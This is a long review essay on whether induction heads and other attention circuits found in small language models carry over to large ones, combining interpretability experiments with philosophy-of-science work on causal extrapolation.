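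This result partly supports the original account. If the jump comes from tokens that can be copied, induction heads are a natural explanation for it, and the contribution claim looks sound for this measure. But the result also makes the measure less useful, because a jump in token-loss difference shows that a model has learned to copy but is little evidence of whether it has learned to infer a task from examples.

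The share of tokens that Hapax drops also helps explain why such a specific skill produces a visible bump in the average loss. Suppose induction heads raise the probability of the correct token from 10% to 30% wherever copying works. The loss on those tokens falls by 1.1 nats. If they make up 31.7% of the text, the average loss falls by about 0.35 nats, which is easy to see on a loss curve. A different skill that brought the same improvement on only one token in 200 would lower the average by less than 0.006 nats. This fits Nanda's guess that many abilities of large models affect too few tokens to change the average.

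After 5,000 steps, the validation loss was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the random-masking control and 3.76 for the Hapax model. If the whole 1.09-nat gap between the Hapax and normal models came from copyable tokens, it would average about 3.4 nats per copyable token, which is more than induction heads alone are likely to contribute. Hapax also trains a model to give repeats a lower probability, and the tokens it drops from the loss include the second word of common pairs such as "of the", which a model could predict from the first word alone.

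### Experiments that promote or delay induction

Three other studies changed how easily induction heads form. In one of them, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025), the results depended strongly on model size.

| Study | Change | Effect on induction heads | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şahin and colleagues | Dropped the loss on copyable tokens | Fewer, weaker and more gradual | Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference | Few-shot accuracy mostly survived, token-loss difference did not |
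| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Dropped or repeated influential training samples | Later or earlier formation | Token-loss difference | Moved with the heads |
| Sabry and Belz | Added copying exercises to the training text | Stronger in small models, no clear increase at 1 billion parameters | Few-shot accuracy | Little change on standard benchmarks, lower on simple function tasks at 1 billion |
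| *What Survives the Reset* | Installed the circuit before training | Present from the start | Perplexity only | Large gain after 30 million words |

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, either without the samples that had most influenced an induction head or with an extra copy of them. These made up at most about 10% of the samples from the period when the head formed. Removing them delayed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

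The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and database entries. As a further control, the researchers inserted text that matched these samples in subject area and in repeated pairs and triples of tokens. This text promoted the heads less than the influential samples did, so short repeats don't fully explain the effect.

The token-loss difference on Wikipedia text rose and fell with the strength of the heads. The paper presents this as direct causal evidence that induction heads are a foundation of in-context learning, but acknowledges possible hidden confounders. For instance, repetitive samples could also teach a model other ways to use context. The heads ended up with similar scores whether the researchers dropped or repeated the samples, so the intervention mainly changed when the heads formed.

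Sabry and Belz mixed synthetic copying exercises into the training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed both kinds of exercise. All models of a given size trained for the same number of updates.

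On 14 standard benchmarks with three examples per prompt, the exercises made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, the average was 24.2% for natural text alone and between 23.6% and 24.3% for the three versions with exercises. On 19 simple function tasks with ten examples, natural text alone scored 20.0%, against about 15% with exercises. Ten of these tasks require the model to pick an item from a list in the prompt, where one would expect practice at copying to help.

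According to the paper's abstract, the exercises reliably increased induction-head activity, but the measurements at 1 billion parameters don't support this. The model trained on natural text had higher early peaks in its induction scores, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six in the model trained on forward copying. Because the exercises didn't clearly strengthen induction at this size, the worse results on function tasks don't show that stronger induction fails to help.

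Sabry and Belz removed the highest-scoring induction head from each layer of the 1-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy on the function tasks fell by 19.5%, in relative terms, in the model trained on natural text and by 8.7% to 14.5% in the others. Removing random heads lowered it by at most 4%. The model trained on natural text depended most on its induction heads even though it had the least training in copying, perhaps because the copying exercises used to train the other models had spread the same function over more heads.

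In *What Survives the Reset* (November 2026), the researchers put the circuit into a 127-million-parameter model before its main training. They copied four induction heads, two previous-token heads and the entire first layer from their English donor into an otherwise random network. After 30 million words of training, this network had 79% of the perplexity advantage that the full donor gave. The figure was 37% with six random heads in place of the circuit's heads. When they kept the rest of the donor but gave the circuit new random weights, 6% of the advantage remained.

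They also wrote the circuit's weights by hand, using statistics from the donor but none of its weights. This gave a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The loss was about 0.23 nats per token lower than with the random start. Besides the two kinds of head in the textbook circuit, the hand-built version needed first-layer heads that copy the current token and a first-layer MLP that writes the same signal at every position. The previous-token heads use that signal to attend by position alone.

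The full English donor's advantage had nearly disappeared after 300 million words, when its perplexity was 32.9 and the random start's was 33.2, a difference of about 0.01 nats. A donor that had been trained on sequences of matching brackets and had formed no induction heads did better than both, with a perplexity of 32.2. The researchers tested the copied and hand-written circuits only after 30 million words, and they did not test few-shot learning or calculate the token-loss difference. The experiment therefore shows that the circuit speeds up early language modelling, but it does not show that the circuit promotes in-context learning in either sense.

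### Where the results conflict

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* concludes that induction heads govern in-context learning, while Şahin and colleagues conclude that the link is weaker than people had thought. This is the sharpest apparent conflict, and most of it comes from how in-context learning is measured. Both studies find that token-loss difference changes when copying does. Only Şahin and colleagues' Hapax experiments tested few-shot learning, so the Pythia results in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* can't contradict them on that measure.

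The ablations by Sabry and Belz also conflict less with Hapax than they first appear to, because over half of their function tasks require the model to pick out an item from the prompt, an ability that Hapax training badly damages. At choosing the first of three items, the 1-billion-parameter Hapax model scored 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

Two studies differ on whether synthetic repetition strengthens induction heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, artificial samples based on the influential ones raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% in all four models, while in the other study the random exercises did not clearly raise them at 1 billion parameters. The first study measured the scores just after inserting the samples and the second measured them at the end of training, so an early boost in the second study could have disappeared before it was measured, much as the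 English donor's perplexity advantage faded with further training. The samples also differed, since XML and LaTeX contain structure that random tokens lack.

The studies' results also conflict on some tasks that don't involve picking from a list. In one, the model has to give the next item in a series, such as the day after Monday. Hapax training raised accuracy on this task from 12.4% to 26.7%, while forward-copying exercises lowered it from 16.8% to 11.8%. The drop is more likely due to the exercises taking training time away from natural text than to copying interfering with the task. The reversed exercises, which don't train forward copying, lowered accuracy to the same 11.8%, and all three kinds of exercise raised perplexity on natural text from 14.1 to 14.9 at this size.

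## What justifies carrying a mechanism from small models to large ones

Experiments such as Hapax require training a model from scratch, which is affordable only for fairly small models. Drawing conclusions about the largest models from them therefore requires extrapolation. Toxicologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn how it affects people.

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott argues that many methodological problems in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

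### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest approach, which Steel calls "simple induction", assumes that what holds in the system under study also holds in the target unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One problem is that people who know little about two systems can name few differences between them, so ignorance makes extrapolation easier to justify.

Argument 6 in the 2022 paper is fairly close to simple induction, though Olsson and colleagues did compare small and large models, which simple induction doesn't require. But seeing no change between them is informative only if a change would have been visible. They also warned that extrapolating over many orders of magnitude requires caution.

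A stronger justification would show that the same mechanism operates in both systems, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019) gives a simple version in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose X causes Y in one population through Z. To check that this mechanism exists in a second population, researchers would have to show that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. But this would already show that X causes Y in the second population, so they would not need evidence from the first.

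Researchers who find that induction heads account for most in-context learning in a two-layer model can't conclude the same about a model with 13 billion parameters unless they know that nothing else in the larger model contributes more. If they knew that, they wouldn't need the evidence from the two-layer model.

### Comparative process tracing

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the system they can study, then compare that system with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

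The main example is aflatoxin, a toxin produced by mould, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it have more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, another cause of liver cancer. Since nobody could ethically run a trial on people, researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The toxin also caused the same type of mutation in living rats as in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

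Researchers can sometimes save more work by looking only at a late stage of the process, on the grounds that earlier differences matter only if they change that stage. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, stress Steel's two conditions for this shortcut, which are that no path bypasses the late stage and that the earlier stages leave a distinctive mark on it.

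The random-token test resembles this shortcut because it does not measure how a head finds a match. However, heads in GPT-2 that use pointer arithmetic produce the same attention pattern as the usual circuit, so the pattern is not enough to identify the earlier stages. Information can also bypass induction heads through other components, such as function-vector heads.

Whether these failures matter depends on the claim. A head that finds the right token by an unusual route still helps the model predict repeated text, so the claim that it contributes holds, but the claim that it works as it does in a two-layer model does not. Induction heads can still contribute something when there is a bypass, but the bypass undermines an inference about their share of the total. *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis* (Wilde and Parkkinen, 2019) summarises Steel's related point about cancer, that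 extrapolating how much a chemical raises the risk requires closer similarity between species than extrapolating that it raises the risk at all.

### Objections from medicine

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) argues that knowledge of mechanisms rarely justifies extrapolation in medicine. It gives four reasons, most of which have a counterpart in language models.

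Knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which was expected to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs also activated a mechanism that nobody had suspected. Knowledge of induction heads is incomplete too, since in Redwood's tests the textbook circuit recovered only about a third of the relevant loss even in a two-layer model.

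Researchers also tend to discover mechanisms under artificial conditions. In the laboratory, St John's wort activates enzymes that break down many drugs, including many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower the levels of certain steroids. Tests on random tokens are similarly artificial, and attention heads that behave alike on them can behave differently on ordinary text.

The third problem is that a mechanism can have opposite effects in different circumstances. For example, drugs that prevent seizures can also cause them. This is less of a problem for neural networks because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a network is a deterministic function, and researchers can repeat an experiment on it exactly.

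Howick and colleagues argue that comparative process tracing doesn't escape the extrapolator's circle. Steel relied on human data to establish that people metabolise aflatoxin as rats do. Once such data exist, they argue, the rat study is redundant.

This last objection seems too strong. Steel requires only that the evidence from the target be too limited to establish the effect by itself, and the human data were that limited. The human data showed how human cells process the toxin, while the rat study showed that exposure leads to tumours. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that the human study used blood samples in the laboratory and did not measure clinical outcomes. If so, it could not have replaced the rat study.

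Wilde and Parkkinen offer a different reply, based on benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as carcinogenic to humans even though studies of cancer in people had not provided sufficient evidence. It had caused tumours in eight species, including mice, monkeys, newts and ducks, and people exposed to it showed important steps of the same mechanism. A result in one species might depend on a peculiarity of that species, but this becomes less likely as the same result is found in more species that differ from one another.

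The same reasoning supports the claim that large models contain induction heads. Researchers have found these heads in models from several organisations, trained on different data, and have found a similar algorithm in Mamba. The six large models in the 2022 study were more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Results are inconsistent for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, since the heads' importance varies with both model size and the measure of in-context learning.

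Pérez-González and Iranzo take a position between these two. They think evidence about mechanisms is much better at blocking an extrapolation than at supporting one. A single relevant difference is enough to block it, but supporting it requires knowing most of the places where the systems might differ. Even then, something else in the target system could mask the effect. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who can eat as much as they like may get hungrier and gain weight.

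Both problems may occur in large language models. Anti-induction heads, which make the repeated token less likely, could mask part of what induction heads do. And because function-vector heads play a greater role in larger models, the smallest models can't show that induction heads are important for few-shot learning in large ones, although they could still matter in some large models.

### Multiple realizability and invariance

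Multiple realizability is the idea that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Philosophers developed it mainly in debates about the mind, where a standard example is that humans and octopuses might both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that a similar idea often motivates research on how neural networks work internally. If many algorithms can solve the same task, we can't tell from a model's success at the task which one it uses.

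A larger network has more heads and layers, and so more ways to carry out any given function. This multiple realizability is a reason to expect a useful function to survive an increase in size, but it gives little reason to expect the same circuit to carry it out.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on the level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and how its physical or mathematical parts carry out that algorithm. Induction in GPT-2 can match induction in Anthropic's models at the first level but differ at the second, since GPT-2's algorithm passes along a position and the algorithm in Anthropic's models passes along a record of the previous token. Mamba seems to use broadly the same algorithm as transformers but implements it with different parts.

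Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the correct one and that the choice depends on what researchers want to do. Researchers can ignore the difference between the two algorithms if they only want to predict that a model will repeat a phrase, but not if they want to stop the repetition by removing previous-token heads, because pointer arithmetic depends instead on heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

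The philosopher James Woodward calls a relationship between cause and effect invariant to the extent that it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the cause or when background conditions change. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only up to a certain weight.

The link between induction heads and copying holds for arbitrary tokens, across several datasets, and in models ranging from two layers to 70 billion parameters. Ordinary one-layer models don't form these heads, and neither did models trained on excerpts of 16 tokens or fewer. But the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has clear support only in small attention-only models, and only when in-context learning is measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens.

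If a relationship is invariant over a tested range, it is reasonable to expect it to hold in another model within that range, but much less reasonable for a model 100 times as large as any tested. Wilde and Parkkinen add that extrapolating from a mechanism works only if the mechanism is fairly insensitive to its surroundings and changing one part doesn't affect the others unpredictably. In Redwood's two-layer model, copying came closer to meeting these conditions than matching, which relied on several other heads.

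A mechanism can also keep its structure while its importance changes. Khosrowi distinguishes between differences in which variables affect which others and differences in how strong those effects are. A large model could connect previous-token heads to induction heads as a small one does, but rely on induction heads for a much smaller share of its in-context learning. Evidence that the connection is the same would then support the claim that large models have induction heads, but not show whether those heads account for most of their in-context learning.

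### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott asks in what respects two circuits can be the same, and proposes five axes for comparing them. The approach borrows from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells in different animals by their genes, function, timing and connections. Trott describes the axes as a starting list that others could extend. The table shows how induction heads do on each.

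| Axis | What a claim of this kind states | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components with a given function exist in each model | Strong, in models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | They form early in every model tested, but the number of tokens depends on the training settings |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Weak |
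| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | Good in three models with about 1 billion active parameters, but GPT-2 may differ |
| Configurational | They correspond to similar structures in the space of weights or activations | Shared eigenvalue patterns in small attention-only models, little evidence in models with MLPs |

In Trott's view, agreement on the functional axis is the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case that the circuits are the same in a deeper sense, and disagreement on them is informative if researchers can link it to a difference between the models.

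The paper finds that induction heads agree on four of the five axes, all except the configurational one. Two of these judgments seem too generous. The paper cites the 2022 study as evidence that the heads occupy similar relative positions, but in that study their relative depth differed between small and full-scale models. It also treats the link to a previous-token head as true by definition, but the 2022 study defines induction heads by their behaviour, and that definition does not require the link.

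### Previous-token attention in 36 models

To try out the framework, Trott measured attention to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. EleutherAI had trained each size from nine different random seeds, which gave 36 models. Trott ran 16 checkpoints of each on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. A head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the token just before the current one:

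R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to every model's highest score at each checkpoint explained 95% of the variance. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia at about the same point in training, as one would expect if the two parts of the circuit develop together.

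Model size still made some difference. Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks. The curves of two models were also more alike if both were large. Trott suggests that this may fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that larger models trained on more data will converge on similar representations.

Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was generally lower in later ones. An alternative measure, which divided attention to the previous token by a token's attention to itself, changed the results on position but not those on timing.

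The consistent timing is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it first appears. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps that double each time, so they locate the onset only to within a factor of about two. The curves of models of different sizes had an average pairwise correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that stay low for most checkpoints and then rise will correlate strongly. All 36 models also had the same training data and a common design, so the study shows that timing is stable when size and seed change but little else does. The largest models had 410 million parameters, about 29 times as many as the smallest.

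Trott chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings don't generalise between seeds of one model, they are unlikely to generalise further. The study measured only where heads attend, not whether they affect predictions or supply information to induction heads.

### Conditions that may have helped

Several features of induction heads might explain why they also appear in large models. If researchers could have recognised these features before looking at large models, they could use the same features to choose other mechanisms that are likely to carry over.

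Trott proposes that a mechanism is more likely to generalise if its function is closely tied to what the model is trained to do. Induction heads work directly on tokens and help to predict the next one, which is the training objective. The Hapax experiment supports this, because the heads became fewer and weaker when copying no longer reduced the loss. Anyone could have seen the connection in advance, but many other abilities also help with prediction, including grammar and factual knowledge, so the criterion doesn't single out induction heads. Trott also arrived at it by looking at why induction heads had succeeded.

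Another plausible condition is that the circuit is simple and the architecture can implement it with few components. Two layers with one head each are enough for induction, and smeared keys, which reduce the requirements further, made in-context learning improve earlier in training. Researchers knew the circuit from two-layer models by the end of 2021, although proofs of how little it requires came later. Simplicity is harder to judge in advance. The circuits that training produces are more complicated than the textbook version, and nobody has proposed a measure of simplicity that could rank mechanisms before researchers find them.

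The mechanism must also help predict the training data at every model size. Large and small models are trained on the same kind of text, and even a very large model can't have memorised a name that an author has just invented. Aoyama and colleagues' experiments support this condition, since the heads formed only when repetition was common and reliable enough. Researchers could have counted repeated pairs before training any model. Lieberum argued in 2022 that induction's usefulness for the data was what mattered. How much repetition real text needs for the heads to form is still unclear.

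A mechanism that forms early in training may be more likely to carry over from small models to large ones, because a large model has had little time by then to develop abilities that a small one lacks. Function-vector heads fit this explanation, since in Pythia they appeared much later than induction heads and their advantage in few-shot tasks grew with model size. But this is only one comparison, and the explanation is speculative. Researchers also learned only in hindsight that induction heads form early, and early formation doesn't guarantee that the same heads will keep the role.

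The last candidate is a test that works without reading the weights, which let other researchers look for induction heads in dozens of models. The advantage of such a test was clear beforehand, but it affects only whether researchers can find a mechanism, not whether the mechanism exists. Relying on these tests may also bias the record of successes, because mechanisms without one could carry over unnoticed. The test can also miss some cases, as Şahin and colleagues found when they penalised the usual attention pattern.

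All five conditions come from looking back at one success, induction heads. Induction heads have many other features, and any of them could appear on a similar list. A fair test would first score a varied set of mechanisms on these conditions, then check which mechanisms exist in larger models. The conditions would gain support if the mechanisms that failed to carry over had scored lower.

### Whether anyone escaped the circle

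The extrapolator's circle was hardly an obstacle to the claim that large models contain induction heads, or to coarse claims about when those heads form, because Anthropic could examine the large models directly. A company can run any text through its own model and record every head's attention, whereas toxicologists can't feed aflatoxin to people. The team measured prefix-matching scores in the 13-billion-parameter model, so it didn't need to infer them from a two-layer model.

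The small models were still useful because they suggested what to measure. Pérez-González and Iranzo distinguish evidence that helps researchers design a study (a heuristic role) from evidence that supports its conclusion (a testing role). The two-layer analysis explained why repeated random tokens are a good test and why previous-token heads should matter. Work on large models had also informed the small-model analysis in the 2021 framework. Neither influence requires assuming that small and large models are alike.

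The majority claim depended on what Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation, which tries to identify the cause of an effect already observed in the target. Large models clearly learned from context, but it was unclear how much of this came from induction heads. Comparative process tracing is best suited to such cases, but the 2022 comparison left out the most important stage, the effect of removing the heads from a large model. Later ablations supplied some of that evidence for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they did not establish that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

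Trott considers whether automated tools that find the circuits in each new model might make extrapolation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe the models' similarities and make sense of their differences. Researchers also can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet or that they can't access.

Extrapolating to a model that nobody has trained yet is what Khosrowi calls predictive extrapolation, where neither the cause nor the effect has occurred in the target. Observational data from the target can't help, but researchers can sometimes study part of the target separately. Before distributing bed nets against malaria, for example, they could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. A developer could similarly train small models with the data and architecture planned for a large one. This would show whether induction improves prediction on that data,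 but not what share of the large model's in-context learning will come from induction heads.

Outside researchers can't see the attention weights of closed models. They can ask such a model to continue a repeated random string, but success would show only that it can copy, not that it uses induction heads to do so, since Mamba can also complete repeated pairs and has no attention heads.

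## How other mechanisms have fared across model size

Researchers first worked out several mechanisms, including induction heads, in small models and then looked for them in larger ones. Comparing these mechanisms helps show whether induction heads are typical. It also provides a rough check of the conditions under which a mechanism might carry over, since those conditions have so far been drawn from induction heads alone.

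### Four tasks in one model family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). In one task, indirect object identification, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the café, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Another gives the start year of a war, such as 1732, and the first two digits of its end year, and the model should choose final digits greater than 32. The other two tasks test whether the model chooses a pronoun that fits a name and a verb that agrees with its subject.

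The researchers estimated how much each connection between components mattered in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated this analysis at many checkpoints.

Earlier work on GPT-2 had described a circuit for the name task. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to steer later heads away from "Tom". Name-mover heads then attend to "Anna" and copy it.

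These steps recurred in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and most stayed stable through the rest of training. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. The 160-million-parameter circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in larger models. Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, hurt performance in GPT-2 but helped in Pythia.

Models of different sizes also learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. On the name task, however, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. As with Trott's Pythia study, the similar timing may not extend to other model families.

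The individual heads were less stable, as with induction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and larger models did little better on most of them. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may show a different pattern.

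### The same tasks in other families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and its results look less uniform. Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the most important group for each task and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
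|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name-mover heads, −18 |
| Later year | Heads that attend to the start year, −69 | No group changes accuracy much | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next item in a sequence | Heads chosen for attending to the current item, −38 | The same kind of head, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Which city a person lives in | Heads that attend to the city, −16 after Xu excluded attention sinks | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

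Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share the same main group with a comparable effect. This seems slightly overstated, because OLMo and OLMoE are similar on the city task.

The models are also more alike on the name task than they appear in the table. S-inhibition heads mattered in all three, though their importance relative to other heads varied. Removing them lowered Pythia's score by 33 points and OLMo's by 32. In OLMoE, removing them left the model's top answer unchanged but reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

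Xu found that removing five name-mover heads from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points. This seems to conflict with the earlier study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that name movers contribute in Pythia models of this size. The results may differ because the studies chose heads differently. Xu looked only at where heads attend, while Tigges and colleagues also required that the heads copy names and that removing them hurt performance.

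A model may also have several ways to do one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes recent findings of this in factual recall, linking names to attributes, and the name task itself. Averaging over many prompts can merge several mechanisms into what looks like one circuit. Two models could also contain the same mechanisms but use them in different proportions.

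Some circuits have carried over well between model families. Saanum and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5 processes repeating sequences, then ran part of the study again on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four had induction heads that became more accurate as a sequence went on. They also had heads that track which kind of chunk the sequence is in, and removing those heads made the induction heads less accurate. This circuit may recur so consistently partly because it extends induction.

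### How many heads it takes to break a circuit

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured how concentrated three circuits are in Pythia and Qwen2.5. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cut a model's performance by 80%. The figures for factual recall use facts that every model in a family knew.

| Model | Induction | Names | Factual recall |
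|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | More than 20 | 5 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M scored below chance on the induction test, so it had no working induction ability to break. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals, but its table gives one.

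In Pythia, the number of heads needed to break induction rose from 22 to 28 as the model grew from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The total number of heads rose faster, from 384 to 1,024, so the share needed fell from about 6% to 3%. Results vary much more between model families than between sizes.

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the Qwen and Pythia models to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set, while every Pythia head has its own. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values.

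The counts for Qwen and Pythia may not be comparable either. Venkatesh argues that disabling one shared set disrupts every head that uses it. If each removal in Qwen worked this way, two to six removals could have affected as many as 14 to 42 heads, a range that includes Pythia's 22 and 28.

Factual recall in Qwen also seems to move to an earlier layer as the model grows. The most important head is in the fifth layer at 0.5 billion parameters and in the first layer at 1.5 and 7 billion. Removing all attention from the first layer lowered accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. The name task shows a similar move, from the last layer to the first. Venkatesh calls the change in factual recall a phase transition, but three sizes are too few to tell whether it is sudden.

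It is also unclear whether the larger models recall facts in the first layer. Venkatesh's controls removed heads only from other layers. When Xu removed five random first-layer heads from OLMo, accuracy on sequences fell by an average of 58 points, apparently because the model needs that layer to process any input. The larger Qwen models may depend on their first layer in the same way.

### Successor heads

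Successor heads are probably the closest parallel to induction heads. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe attention heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They first found these heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, and then in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 2.

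The researchers tested for successor heads using the weights alone, even though the models have MLP layers. They passed a token's embedding through the first MLP and a head's output-value circuit, then converted the result into logits. For "Monday", the head passed if "Tuesday" got a higher logit than every other day. They counted it as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters.

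The test is practical because a successor head, unlike an induction head, needs only one token as input, so every token can go through the first MLP separately.

Gould and colleagues also found part of the mechanism behind the heads. The first MLP's output contains ten features that roughly represent a number's last digit. The feature for 2 appears in "2", "32" and "February". Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head produce "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, these replacements worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They did not work for days or letters. The team found similar number features in other models.

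In Pythia-1.4B, succession accounted for only 38% of the strongest successor head's loss reduction on ordinary text. The head also helped complete acronyms, among other things. Unlike induction heads, successor heads formed without a visible phase change.

Later work supports the claim that successor heads recur, but makes it less clear how much they matter. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that these heads formed at about the same time as induction heads. Their successor behaviour later weakened, but performance on the year task, which they support, did not decline.

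In Xu's sequence task, removing the heads chosen for attending to the current item barely affected OLMoE, while removing previous-token heads lowered its score by 58 points. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token. These results suggest that a model can continue a sequence without relying mainly on heads that attend in the expected way. Either model may still have successor heads, because Xu did not use the test on the weights.

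### A skill that the smaller models lacked

Researchers can't find the mechanism for a task in a small model that can't do the task. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this problem in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), when they studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions.

When the model had to give the letter of the correct answer, accuracy was 25% with 1 billion parameters, 26% with 7 billion and 68% with 70 billion. Guessing would give 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answer instead of its letter, so it had learned a little about the subject but couldn't connect it to a letter. Again, only the largest model did better than chance on an artificial test that required no factual knowledge.

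32 attention heads and 13 MLPs made up 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some heads, called content gatherers, carry information about the correct answer's text to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and make the model more likely to output it.

Induction heads would have been a misleading guide to this circuit, whose heads attended to the letters themselves. Induction might have suggested that the model copied each letter's identity into the text of its answer, then attended to the right text and read off the letter, much as an induction head uses a record of the previous token. The researchers ruled out this mechanism given where the heads attended, since each letter comes before its answer and information can only move forward through the text.

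The team's account of the correct-letter heads is incomplete. The heads seemed to represent "the nth item in a list", but when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The methods for finding circuits were the main thing that carried over to the large model.

Lieberum and colleagues think the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared only in the largest model because such questions are rare in training text, not because they are especially hard for neural networks. If so, the model size at which the ability appears should depend on the training data.

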